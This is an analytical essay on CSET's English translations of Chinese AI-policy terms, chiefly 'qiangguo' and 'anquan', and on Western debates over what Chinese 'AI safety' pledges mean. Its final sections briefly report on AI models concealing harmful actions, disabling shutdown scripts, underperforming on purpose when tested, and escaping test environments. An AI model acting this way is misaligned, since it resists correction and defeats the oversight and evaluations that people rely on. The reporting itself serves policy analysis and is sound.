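# How CSET translates contested Chinese terms in AI policy: "safety", "security", "intelligentized", "controllable"

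## How CSET translates, and why it gave up "superpower"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. It publishes English translations of Chinese documents on technology, such as five-year plans, white papers, laws, and standards. Many people who write about Chinese AI policy in English do not read Chinese, so they depend on translations like these.

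Some of the most important words in those documents have no single English equivalent. Four that recur are qiangguo (强国, literally "strong nation"), anquan (安全, "safety" or "security"), zhinenghua (智能化, literally "making intelligent") and kekong (可控, "controllable"). The translator's choice of English word can change how ambitious or threatening a sentence looks. CSET changed its translation of qiangguo, and its translation manager has explained why in some detail.

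### Who translates, and what the reader gets

CSET usually sends the Chinese text to an outside agency, Etcetera Language Group, and its translation manager, Ben Murphy, edits the result. Murphy previously spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and editor, according to CSET's profile page *Ben Murphy*. In an essay for fellow translators, Murphy says his work includes setting guidelines for "tricky" words. A rendering that recurs across CSET's translations therefore probably reflects his guidelines rather than the first translator's preference.

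CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) is typical of the format. The Chinese original lists the Party's priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). The first page has a short summary by CSET, the title in both languages, the publisher of the Chinese text, links to the original and an archived copy, the date of the translation, and the names of the agency and the editor. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) has nearly the same layout, plus an exchange rate for the yuan.

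CSET puts the Chinese characters in brackets after some English phrases, as in "new quality productive forces (新质生产力)". Footnotes headed "Translator's note" explain slogans, institutions and choices of wording. In CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition*, superscript letters mark these notes, and CSET tells readers that the notes are not in the Chinese source.

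A reader who knows no Chinese can copy the bracketed characters, search for them in another document, and find out whether two different English phrases translate the same Chinese term. The summary on the first page deserves a little more caution, since it is CSET's own writing. In its summary of the 2026 translation, CSET writes that the document was approved at the "Fifth Plenum" (full meeting) of the current Central Committee, but the translated text below gives the Fourth Plenum, on October 23, 2025.

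Murphy also keeps a public spreadsheet of terms, the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, with support from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data platform that CSET launched in 2022. The glossary has five columns: the Chinese term, the English translation, translator's notes, the pronunciation in Roman letters, and the date of the last change. Some entries date from July 2021 and others from early 2026. Anyone may reuse the glossary for non-commercial purposes with credit, and the Chinese-language division of the American Translators Association lists it among its terminology resources.

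The entries cover missiles, cancer drugs, chip companies, Party slogans and "AI alignment" (AI对齐). When more than one English version is in use, Murphy lists the others after the word "Alternatives". Alibaba Cloud is also listed as Aliyun, for example, and a city in Xinjiang as Aral, Alar or Alaer. When he is unsure of a translation, he marks the entry as tentative. For example, he found no English name for a large AI model from the company 360 on its website and settled on "360 Smart Brain", partly because the press was already using "Smart Brain".

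Most of these cases are easy. Aliyun and Alibaba Cloud are the same company, so a reader who sees either name will not draw a wrong conclusion about Chinese policy. The possible translations of qiangguo, however, differ in meaning.

### The trouble with "superpower"

In December 2020 Murphy published a translation of the Party's proposal for the previous plan, the 14th. The proposal uses qiangguo 15 times, in what Murphy identifies as two senses. One use is about China's overall standing in the world, with the goal of being a modernized socialist qiangguo by 2049, the centennial of the People's Republic. The other 14 are about China becoming or remaining a leader in a particular field, such as education, sports, manufacturing, trade, or science and technology.

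Murphy first translated the word as "superpower" for two reasons. English speakers use "superpower" loosely for a country that excels at something (his example is Jamaica in track and field), and this sense fits 14 of the 15 occurrences quite well. DigiChina, a Stanford project, had also been using "cyber superpower" for wangluo qiangguo (网络强国). Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* describes the project as translating and explaining Chinese technology policy for English readers.

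Scholars of Chinese foreign policy and strategy, including one of Murphy's former professors, objected to "superpower", though the other translators did not. The scholars pointed out that Chinese already has a word for "superpower", chaoji daguo (超级大国, literally "ultra-great power"), and that it is an insult. Chinese writers began using it for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and they still use it for the United States. For decades, Party theorists have accused superpowers of abusing their strength and seeking hegemony. They never call China a superpower, because that would amount to admitting that it has the same ambition.

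If Chinese leaders ever started to describe China as a future chaoji daguo, that would be a very big shift in foreign policy. But readers who depend on English translations, and who had been seeing "superpower" in them for years, might not notice the change.

This objection is stronger than a complaint about dictionary meaning. Taken alone, "superpower" was a defensible translation of most of those 15 occurrences. But it would have given two Chinese words, one a national goal and the other an accusation, the same English translation. Even with every sentence translated about right, readers couldn't have noticed a change from one Chinese word to the other. Murphy thought the critics had made a very good point and dropped "superpower".

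### World powers and powerhouses

His solution was to split the word. For overall standing, qiangguo becomes "world power". For a single field it becomes "powerhouse". "Superpower" goes back to chaoji daguo. The plainer word daguo (大国, literally "big country") gets two renderings of its own, and the whole scheme looks like this:

| Chinese term | Overall standing | A single field |
|---|---|---|
| daguo (大国) | great power | power, as in "manufacturing power" |
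| qiangguo (强国) | world power | powerhouse, as in "manufacturing powerhouse" |
| chaoji daguo (超级大国) | superpower | not used |

A qiangguo ranks above a daguo in both columns. A Chinese policy document may say that the country is already a manufacturing daguo but still has to become a manufacturing qiangguo. If a translation used "power" for both terms, English readers would miss that ambition.

CSET was using the new wording within about five months. A footnote in its May 2021 translation gives the 2049 goal as a "rich, strong, democratic, civilized, harmonious, beautiful modernized socialist world power", and the title of Article VIII refers to the "manufacturing powerhouse strategy". In February 2026 CSET used the same two terms and explained why in a footnote, which covers the literal meaning, others' occasional use of "superpower", the two senses, and the ranking above daguo. A separate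 note explains the translation of daguo.

"Powerhouse" works better than "world power" because it needs no explanation. Any English reader will take a manufacturing powerhouse to be more than a manufacturing power. Murphy thinks "world power" sounds stronger than "great power", but many readers would rank the two equally or in the opposite order. They can learn only from the footnote that CSET intends "world power" as the stronger term, so the distinction is lost when a journalist uses the phrase without the footnote.

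The split also depends on judgement. CSET acknowledges in its 2026 notes that the rendering depends on where "the translator judges" that one sense or the other applies. Murphy reports that DigiChina's translators favour "cyber superpower", so English readers may see the same Chinese phrase as "cyber superpower" from DigiChina at Stanford and "cyber powerhouse" from CSET at Georgetown. Murphy accepts the loose English sense of "superpower", and used qiangguo for it when he edited a Chinese translation of a speech by the American cabinet member Gina Raimondo.

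### One Chinese term, one English term

Murphy concedes that giving qiangguo more than one English translation broke one of his own general principles, which is to translate each Chinese term the same way every time. That consistency lets policy readers follow a term from one document to the next. The scholars who complained about "superpower" wanted the converse, that different Chinese terms have different English translations.

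Murphy's defence is that the rule cannot work for many words. Weisheng (卫生) means "health" in one sentence and "sanitation" or "hygiene" in another. His other example is anquan.

The Chinese term anquan covers both safety and security. In ordinary English, safety means protection from unintended harm, such as an accident or a fault, and security means protection from people who intend harm, such as thieves or hackers.

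Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), cites the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which signalled a turn toward national security and criminal misuse. That change is hard to express in Chinese technical writing, which has long used anquan for both "safety" and "security". Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security. Official names of laws and standards would stay the same, so translators will still encounter the ambiguous word. CSET addresses the ambiguity in a footnote and leaves the choice of English word to the translator.

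CSET declares anquan and qiangguo as exceptions, but there are also undeclared ones. The Party's goal for 2021, quanmian jiancheng xiaokang shehui (全面建成小康社会), is "a well-off society in an all-round way" in CSET's 2021 translation and "a moderately prosperous society" in its 2026 translation. Readers can tell that the term is the same only because both translations include the Chinese in brackets. The 2026 footnote doesn't mention the earlier wording. This difference is unlikely to make anyone misjudge Chinese intentions, but it is the sort of inconsistency the principle is meant to prevent.

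Some people doubt that translations should be fixed and literal. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* questions whether a word-for-word translation is automatically faithful, and how much ordinary English readers understand of a phrase like "Four-Pronged strategy". CSET usually translates slogans literally and explains them in footnotes. "Four Comprehensivelys" is hardly English, but the footnote lists all four in both languages. This suits an analyst tracking the phrase better than a casual reader.

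### Why translate what Xinhua has already translated?

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published an English version of the 15th Five-Year Plan proposal on October 28, 2025, the same date as the Chinese text. CSET published its translation three and a half months later. CSET explains in the first footnote that it made an independent translation with many notes because, in the translation manager's opinion, Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance of the Chinese version".

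CSET gives no example in that footnote, but readers can test the opinion against the linked archived copy of Xinhua's version. In the title, CSET translates jianyi (建议) as "Proposal", while Xinhua uses "Recommendations". Both words sound rather mild for a document on which the national legislature will base its detailed plan, but CSET's summary explains the document's authority on the first page.

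CSET's suspicion of official English translations has some support elsewhere. Bell (2022), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reviewed disputes over statements by China's foreign ministry and found its translations uneven. Some convey a different message from the Chinese, at times perhaps on purpose, partly because the Chinese text is written more for readers at home. Bell does not recommend discarding the English versions, because they are less concerned with the leadership's domestic image and so may be closer to what diplomats tell other governments. Bell studied diplomatic statements, not Party plans, so the findings support CSET's complaint only by analogy. They do suggest reading the official translation alongside CSET's.

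### Johnston's case for checking translations

The "superpower" problem was about a possible future misreading, but Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, describes one that he thinks has already happened. In November 2020 the policy planning staff of the US State Department published a report on China. Early in the report, they quoted a 2013 speech in which Xi Jinping, in their translation, looks ahead to "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". They took this as evidence that Beijing wants global hegemony. Other writers repeated the line, and one professor used it to argue that the debate over China's intentions had grown stale.

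In *Translation Matters*, Johnston translates the Chinese phrase 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来 as "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". A special Chinese comma for items in a list separates the three parts, so the grammar does not make dominance the final result of anything, and the last item is the future. Johnston grants that dictionaries give "dominant position" for youshi (优势), in the middle item, but the word also means "advantage", as in "competitive advantage".

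Chinese writers also apply the phrase to high technology in Hunan province, students' prospects in life, and the development of the city of Hohhot. The first two items swap places in about a quarter of the newspaper articles that Johnston surveyed. Only one of 381 articles about Xi's diplomatic thought contains the phrase, which would be strange if it were a coded statement of foreign policy. Johnston allows that internal Party documents might support the State Department's reading, but knows of none that has surfaced.

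Some of Johnston's evidence is official English translations, which mostly use "advantage". This is in tension with CSET's low opinion of Xinhua's English. An official translation is good evidence of how Beijing wants a phrase to sound abroad, but weaker evidence of what it means to Party members. Johnston's argument relies mainly on counts of Chinese usage, which do not have this weakness.

Johnston wants experts to routinely check politically important translations, and suggests three ways to do it. Analysts could send the translations to anonymous reviewers, as journals do with articles, or post them on a wiki where language experts comment. Or authors could add a note that lists alternative translations, assesses how valid each one is, and explains their choice.

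CSET already does much of the last of these. Its note on qiangguo gives the literal meaning, the rival rendering and the rule the translator followed, but not the argument against "superpower", which readers have to find in Murphy's essay. Outside experts did review this translation, but only after it was published, and only because some scholars, one of whom had taught Murphy, read it and objected.

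## "Safety" or "security" in China's generative AI standard

CSET has attached the same footnote about anquan to its translations of four successive versions of one text. The text sets requirements for companies that offer generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, to the public in China. The final version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, oversaw the work. The drafters came from companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, from universities, and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

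The Chinese authors supplied their own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's title has "Safety" in place of "security".

### Four stages, one footnote

TC260 published a draft in October 2023, and CSET published its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), within a month. The committee released a revised text as a technical document in February 2024, and CSET translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In May 2024 the committee proposed the text as a draft national standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The final standard came out in Chinese in 2025, and CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is dated May 28, 2026.

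In all four, CSET points out the ambiguity of anquan and quotes the official English title. It then explains that it departs from that title and writes "safety" in most cases because the authors are "mainly discussing the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems" rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage", which CSET would call security. Readers therefore learn about the other translation and can check CSET's reason against the text.

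The footnote stayed the same through changes to the standard's text. The October 2023 draft had no clause on attacks against a model. The February 2024 document required providers to watch for malicious inputs, audit their code for vulnerabilities, and assess the supply chain of their chips and software. It also said providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and focus on "security risks" such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The committee dropped that passage from the May 2024 draft, but added data theft and adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model fail) to the list of things to watch for.

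The final standard also drops the supply-chain assessment, but it requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to send security patches to models that run on users' own devices. CSET's reason therefore fits the October 2023 draft better than the final text. A few clauses on hacking don't refute it, though, because CSET wrote "mainly" and most of the standard is still about what a model produces.

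### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 "safety risks" in five groups. The list hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, and most of the testing rules refer to it. The last column below applies CSET's distinction to each group. The standard itself does not sort the risks this way.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Accident or attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | mostly neither |
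| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | usually accident |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | mixed |
| Rights of other people | 7 | health, reputation, likeness, privacy | mixed |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | gross factual errors, unhelpful answers | accident |

The two risks in the accuracy group are plainly accidents, although they apply only to services with higher requirements, such as medical information or psychological counseling. Discrimination is usually accidental too, because a model can pick up a prejudice from its training data without anyone intending it. Some of the commercial and personal harms could be either accidental or deliberate. For example, a chatbot may reveal private data because of a fault or because a thief found a way to extract it. Using algorithms to compete unfairly is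 deliberate, but the company itself would be doing it.

None of the 31 items on the list is an attack on an AI system as such, which helps CSET's case but does not make them all accidents. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. A model might write this because its training data contained it, which a developer could fairly call an unforeseen problem, or because a user deliberately asked for it, which is closer to abuse. The breach is the same in both cases. The standard classifies outputs by their content, while CSET's footnote classifies harms by whether someone intended them, so a single item in the standard can cover both intended and unintended harms.

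That first item is about protecting the state, which is normally called "security" in English. CSET follows this usage in the second item on its list of "safety risks", which is "endangering national security".

The final standard's numerical requirements also emphasize core-values and discrimination risks. Providers need a list of at least 10,000 keywords for finding forbidden content, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. Tests of whether a model refuses improper questions must cover the same 17 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions.

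Providers must also check data sources before collecting from them and reject any with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content. That phrase mainly covers the first four groups of risks, which contain 29 of the 31 on the list. It leaves out the two risks about accuracy and reliability, which are the clearest examples of accidental harm.

A provider cannot pass by making a chatbot refuse to discuss politics. It must also build a second set of questions that the model should answer, including questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. The purpose is to get acceptable answers on sensitive subjects as well as to block bad ones, so the description "prevention of accidents" does not fit well.

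### What CSET's summaries add

CSET describes the standard differently outside the footnote. In an overview of its translations on the subject, CSET (2025) explains that the Chinese standards reflect the leadership's concern that generative AI may "output content that the Communist Party finds objectionable". A year earlier, on the first page of its translation of the May 2024 draft, CSET wrote that the draft "primarily focuses" on preventing such content. Its examples include pornography, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

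These statements do not strictly contradict the footnote. A Chinese company doesn't want its chatbot to criticize the Party, so such criticism would be an unforeseen problem for the company. Still, readers will picture malfunctions if they read only the footnote and censorship if they read only a summary. The summaries match the keyword quotas more closely than the footnote does.

The summary on the final translation is less helpful. CSET mentions the new detail on personal information and copyright, and doubts that companies in a cutthroat market will follow the stricter rules, but does not mention the Party. A reader who starts there must read as far as Appendix A, on page 17, to learn what kind of "safety" the standard covers.

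### The case for "safety"

A better argument for CSET's choice than the one in its footnote is that English-speaking AI developers already use "safety" for the problem of harmful outputs, whoever causes them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classifies probing a language model for harmful outputs as safety work because it explores the harms that the model poses. Such probing does not measure how well the model resists hostile inputs, which the paper classifies as security.

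Zhao, the Wuhan researcher who wants separate Chinese words for the two ideas, borrows a similar rule of thumb from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. Zhao stresses that one kind of harm can lead to the other, as when a cyberattack disables a train's brakes.

On this test, nearly all of the 31 risks count as safety risks. If a chatbot calls for separatism, the authorities regard the output itself as harmful, whether or not a user tricked the model into producing it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), like CSET, separates unintentional from intentional harm, and it limits AI safety to design flaws and other non-malicious causes. That definition has the same problem with political content as CSET's footnote. The translation "safety" is easier to defend than CSET's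 reason for choosing it.

The way companies test their models also suggests that the standard is mainly about content. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise observes that the tests are simple questions and answers. Testers don't have to try to trick the model into saying something forbidden, as an attacker would. An English reader who saw "security requirements" in the standard's title might expect rules on passwords, encryption and intruders, but would find mostly rules on content.

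But translating anquan as "safety" hides a connection that is plain in Chinese. The full title of the final standard contains anquan twice, first in wangluo anquan (网络安全, "cybersecurity") and then in the phrase that CSET translates as "safety requirements". CSET's English introduction also uses both words in one sentence, where new "cybersecurity risks" make it urgent to establish "safety baselines". Providers must update their keyword lists, which are largely about political content and discrimination, at least weekly according to "actual cybersecurity requirements". The committee evidently considers keeping forbidden content out of a chatbot to be part of cybersecurity. An English reader might notice this if CSET had used the official "security" in the title.

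### Both words in one translation

CSET says it uses "safety" only "in most cases", and some of the exceptions are sensible. Section 5.2, which covers what the model produces, is titled "Model Output Safety". Section 5.5, which covers preventing leaks and improper access by separating the training system from the one that serves users, is titled "Model Environment Security". An English-speaking engineer would probably choose the same words.

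Other exceptions look like slips. Appendix B of the standard explains how to assess each requirement in the main text, so its wording should match. In CSET's English it often doesn't:

| Subject | Main text | Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training and user systems | "Model Environment Security" | "Model Environment Safety" |
| What data labelers must recognize | "safety and security risks" | "safety risks" |
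| Services in sensitive fields | "security protection measures" | "safety protection measures" |
| Problems that monitoring turns up | "safety issues" | "security issues" |

The Chinese is presumably the same on both sides of each row, since the appendix restates the requirements closely. But CSET does not print the characters at these points, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't tell whether the wording differs. Someone preparing a compliance checklist from the English might reasonably conclude that data labelers need to recognize two kinds of risk but that an assessor will ask about only one.

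Despite Murphy's principle of consistency, CSET's translations show similar differences between versions. In the translations of the October 2023 draft and the February 2024 document, a company needs a "safety management strategy" when it updates a model. This becomes a "security management strategy" in the May 2024 translation and "safety" again in the final standard. An analyst comparing the versions to trace how Chinese policy developed could take this for a change of emphasis.

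CSET also translates anquan (安全) differently in the names of two related standards. In the introduction to the final text, it lists "Data Annotation Safety Specifications" (GB/T 45674) and "Security Specifications" for training data (GB/T 45652). The Chinese titles of both drafts, which CSET printed in its 2025 overview, end in the same four characters, anquan guifan (安全规范). The translator may have chosen "security" for the second title because it is about data and "data security" is a common phrase. But the same sentence recommends these "Security Specifications" to readers whose focus is on "the safety of pre-training and fine-tuning data".

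### Other notes, other defaults

CSET's defaults also vary from document to document. In its February 2026 translation of the Party's proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, a CSET footnote makes the same distinction between the two words but lets the translator choose "safety", "security" or "safety and security". The footnote is attached to the goal of a "clean, low-carbon, safe, secure, and efficient" energy system, where CSET translates the single word anquan as both "safe" and "secure". That seems right, since a power grid needs protection from both breakdowns and saboteurs. Elsewhere in the proposal, where the Party wants to plan for development and anquan together, CSET uses "security" alone.

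CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* defaults to "security", the reverse of its default in the generative AI standard. CSET tells readers that "security" is more appropriate throughout most of the white paper, and that it will also use "security" wherever the choice is debatable. A working group of the same committee, TC260, produced the white paper under an earlier English name for the committee. The two translations had the same translation agency and editor.

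The difference may be justified, because the white paper covers AI generally and discusses threats to AI systems at length, while the generative AI standard is mostly about content. But the default translation applies in doubtful cases, and a reader who searches CSET's site for TC260's work on "AI safety" will find the generative AI standard much more easily than the white paper. CSET finished translating the final standard three months after the Five-Year Plan proposal, and kept its 2023 footnote instead of the looser one.

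### What other translators do

Bit Wise uses "security risks" for the list of 31, for simplicity and to match the official English title. It first explains that anquan covers both safety and security, and that some of the risks are closer to safety and others to security. It also identifies political censorship as the main purpose, calling it "the bottom line for this standard". CSET made the opposite word choice, but its summaries suggest much the same understanding of the text.

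Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, prefers to keep both words. His newsletter ChinAI covered a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, in an issue titled *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "Safety" alone in the headline but phrases like "AI smartphone safety/security capabilities" in the text. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 report on Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, also uses "Safety/Security" in its translation of the draft standard's title, with a footnote cautioning readers that CSET's title differs from the official English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) titles its Appendix A "Main Safety and Security Risks".

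Translating the term as "safety/security" shows that the Chinese covers both meanings, and it works well in a title. It is less useful in a long technical text, where each clause usually has one of the two meanings and readers want to know which. For example, the heading "Model Environment Safety/Security" does not help an engineer who has to separate two computer systems.

*Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), a translation of another CAICT paper from Stanford's DigiChina project, uses "security" almost throughout. Its "algorithmic security risks" include defects in a model, and its "societal security risks" include unemployment caused by automation. Neither involves an attacker, so the English sounds strange, but readers can at least see how broadly CAICT used the Chinese word.

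DigiChina had used "safety" the year before, in Jeffrey Ding's translation *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018). Its section "Artificial Intelligence Safety Issues" is about machines whose decisions may have consequences their designers did not foresee.

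## What Western readers infer from "AI safety" in Chinese documents

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge called 人工智能安全承诺 ("Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments"). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the start-up Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the developer of TikTok.

Some Western readers concluded that Chinese developers were starting to share Western concerns about catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Others thought that "safety" in the pledge primarily meant political security. They disagree largely about what a Chinese company means when it promises anquan.

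### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Companies promise to set up safety teams, test models before release with "red-teaming" experts (people who try to make a model misbehave), protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and carry out "frontier safety and security research". The alliance is an industry body that works closely with CAICT, the government think tank.

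The alliance released the pledge in both languages, so the English wording is the alliance's, not CSET's. The English often uses "safety and security" where the Chinese title has only anquan. The sixth part contains the promise closest to Western worries about runaway AI. In it, the companies promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The English text groups these with bias and discrimination as "security risks", although many English-speaking researchers would call all three safety problems.

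The pledge does not mention weapons, catastrophes, the Party or political content. Both readings therefore depend on other documents.

### The comparison with Seoul

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with commitments that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found "strong similarity" and sometimes identical language, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. In Singer's view, China often launches a domestic project in the Party's own vocabulary before it joins an international effort. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 summit in Britain.

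Singer also points out that the Chinese pledge lacks the red lines in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to define which risks are intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level, according to MLex (2025). Singer suggests that Beijing could see such red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wants AI to help the economy.

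This difference weakens the comparison considerably, because the red lines are the part of the Seoul commitments most clearly about catastrophe. Safety teams, testing and transparency would suit a company worried about any kind of harm, including forbidden political content. The shared wording is good evidence that the Chinese drafters had read the Seoul text, but weaker evidence that they had the same worries.

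Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT then asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by mid-March 2025. The request referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities. CAICT was evidently concerned with more than what chatbots say about politics.

Singer later became more cautious. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) still describes the pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments, but reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their promises and that compliance elsewhere was also "patchy". It describes the safety of the most advanced AI as a lower priority for China than development and economic growth.

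### Colville's objection

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied to Singer in July 2025. Colville interprets "safety" through the rules companies must follow, especially the generative AI standard, which lists many political risks. Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they can legally launch it. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standard. Work on it had begun by February 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they made their pledge. Colville concludes that the standard is "probably a fair reflection" of what the pledge means by safety and security.

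The overlap proves that many of the companies knew both texts, but not that they meant the same thing by anquan in each. A company may accept anquan as political control in a standard it has to meet and use the word more broadly in a voluntary pledge. Colville also mentions that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and another Carnegie researcher, Matt Sheehan. That could equally show that the same people work on both kinds of anquan.

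Colville also slightly overstates Singer's claim. Singer sees a "strong similarity" between two sets of promises, but Colville describes it as a similarity in thinking about catastrophic risk. Singer did invite this reading by writing of a "surprising consensus" among developers. Singer also takes "red-teaming" to mean a search for severe threats, while Colville identifies it with the standard's bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

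Colville then tried some questions on three Chinese chatbots. Asked in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programs but added government-sponsored ones. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that there was any such process.

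These answers are good evidence that the models follow the Party line, at least on these subjects, but they are poor evidence about the pledge, mainly because a company can censor its chatbot and still test whether its agents resist being shut down. Colville also reports only two questions, with no repeated trials and no Western chatbot for comparison, and gives just one model's answer to the second.

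*'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025), by researchers from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, claims that Beijing's definition of AI safety "prioritises regime security above human wellbeing". It describes AI that censors text and images, monitors speech in Uyghur and Tibetan, helps to draft indictments, and watches prisoners' faces. These serious abuses are evidence of how the state uses AI, but the article quotes no Chinese definition of AI safety. It also objects that Silicon Valley's definition ignores abuse by governments, which is an argument about what "AI safety" ought to cover and doesn't depend on how anyone translates *anquan*.

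Readers can distrust Chinese political vocabulary without reaching Colville's conclusion. Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues (2025) warn in the *Decoding China Dictionary* that Beijing gives terms such as "democracy" and "human rights" its own meanings, but their introduction lists AI safety, consumer rights and environmental protection as examples of policy that is not repressive. David Bandurski, who co-founded the dictionary, is also the executive director of the China Media Project.

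### Clues from the surrounding text

Before the companies signed their pledge, Sheehan (2024) explained in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that anquan can refer both to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate and to much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous and chooses one word where the context makes the meaning clear.

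According to Sheehan, senior Party leaders who called for safe or secure AI seemed for years to mean national security and China's own control of the technology. Sheehan argues that official usage then began to include extreme risks. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this in 2023.

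The most important example is from July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's top leaders, called for a system to oversee AI anquan, which the official English version translates as "safety". The clause appears in a section on national security, in a part on public security that also covers disasters, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. Generative AI content comes up in a different section. Based on this placement, Sheehan says "with confidence" that the clause is not about content, and takes it to mean large-scale threats to the public.

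This method is better than using a dictionary, but it doesn't show which large-scale threats the leaders had in mind. Sheehan admits that later official commentary was mixed. One explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

A reader who searches only for "safety" will also miss relevant work. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-authored a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. The paper warns that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Few Chinese papers are closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety, yet *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites this one under the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General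 Intelligence*.

The same report describes Chinese tests in which anquan covers both the subject Singer hopes for and the one Colville fears. The "safety and values" part of FlagEval, a testing platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". CAICT's platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content, "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". The last two checks may reflect a concern about losing control.

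### Texts that name the risk

Chinese documents from 2025 and 2026 often name the danger, usually as shikong (失控, "loss of control"), so readers no longer have to infer it from anquan.

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, found that TC260, the committee behind the generative AI standard, had plans for standards on loss of control. They appear in a draft list of 24 current and future standards that the committee published in January 2025. One would be a guide to building "guardrails", though Concordia could not tell whether anyone was writing it. Concordia also describes technical papers by Chinese researchers, including one in which a team with members from Tsinghua University ran 14,400 simulated high-stakes decisions with 12 language models. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them. Concordia is not a neutral observer, since it has worked with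 the Shanghai AI Lab on managing such risks, but readers can check the documents it cites.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it calls for humans to keep the final decision and for "circuit breakers" that could stop an AI system in extreme situations. They add that the framework is not binding, and that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

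TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific. One of its five principles is "preventing loss of control". A box in the Chinese text is clear regardless of how anquan is interpreted. It describes reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

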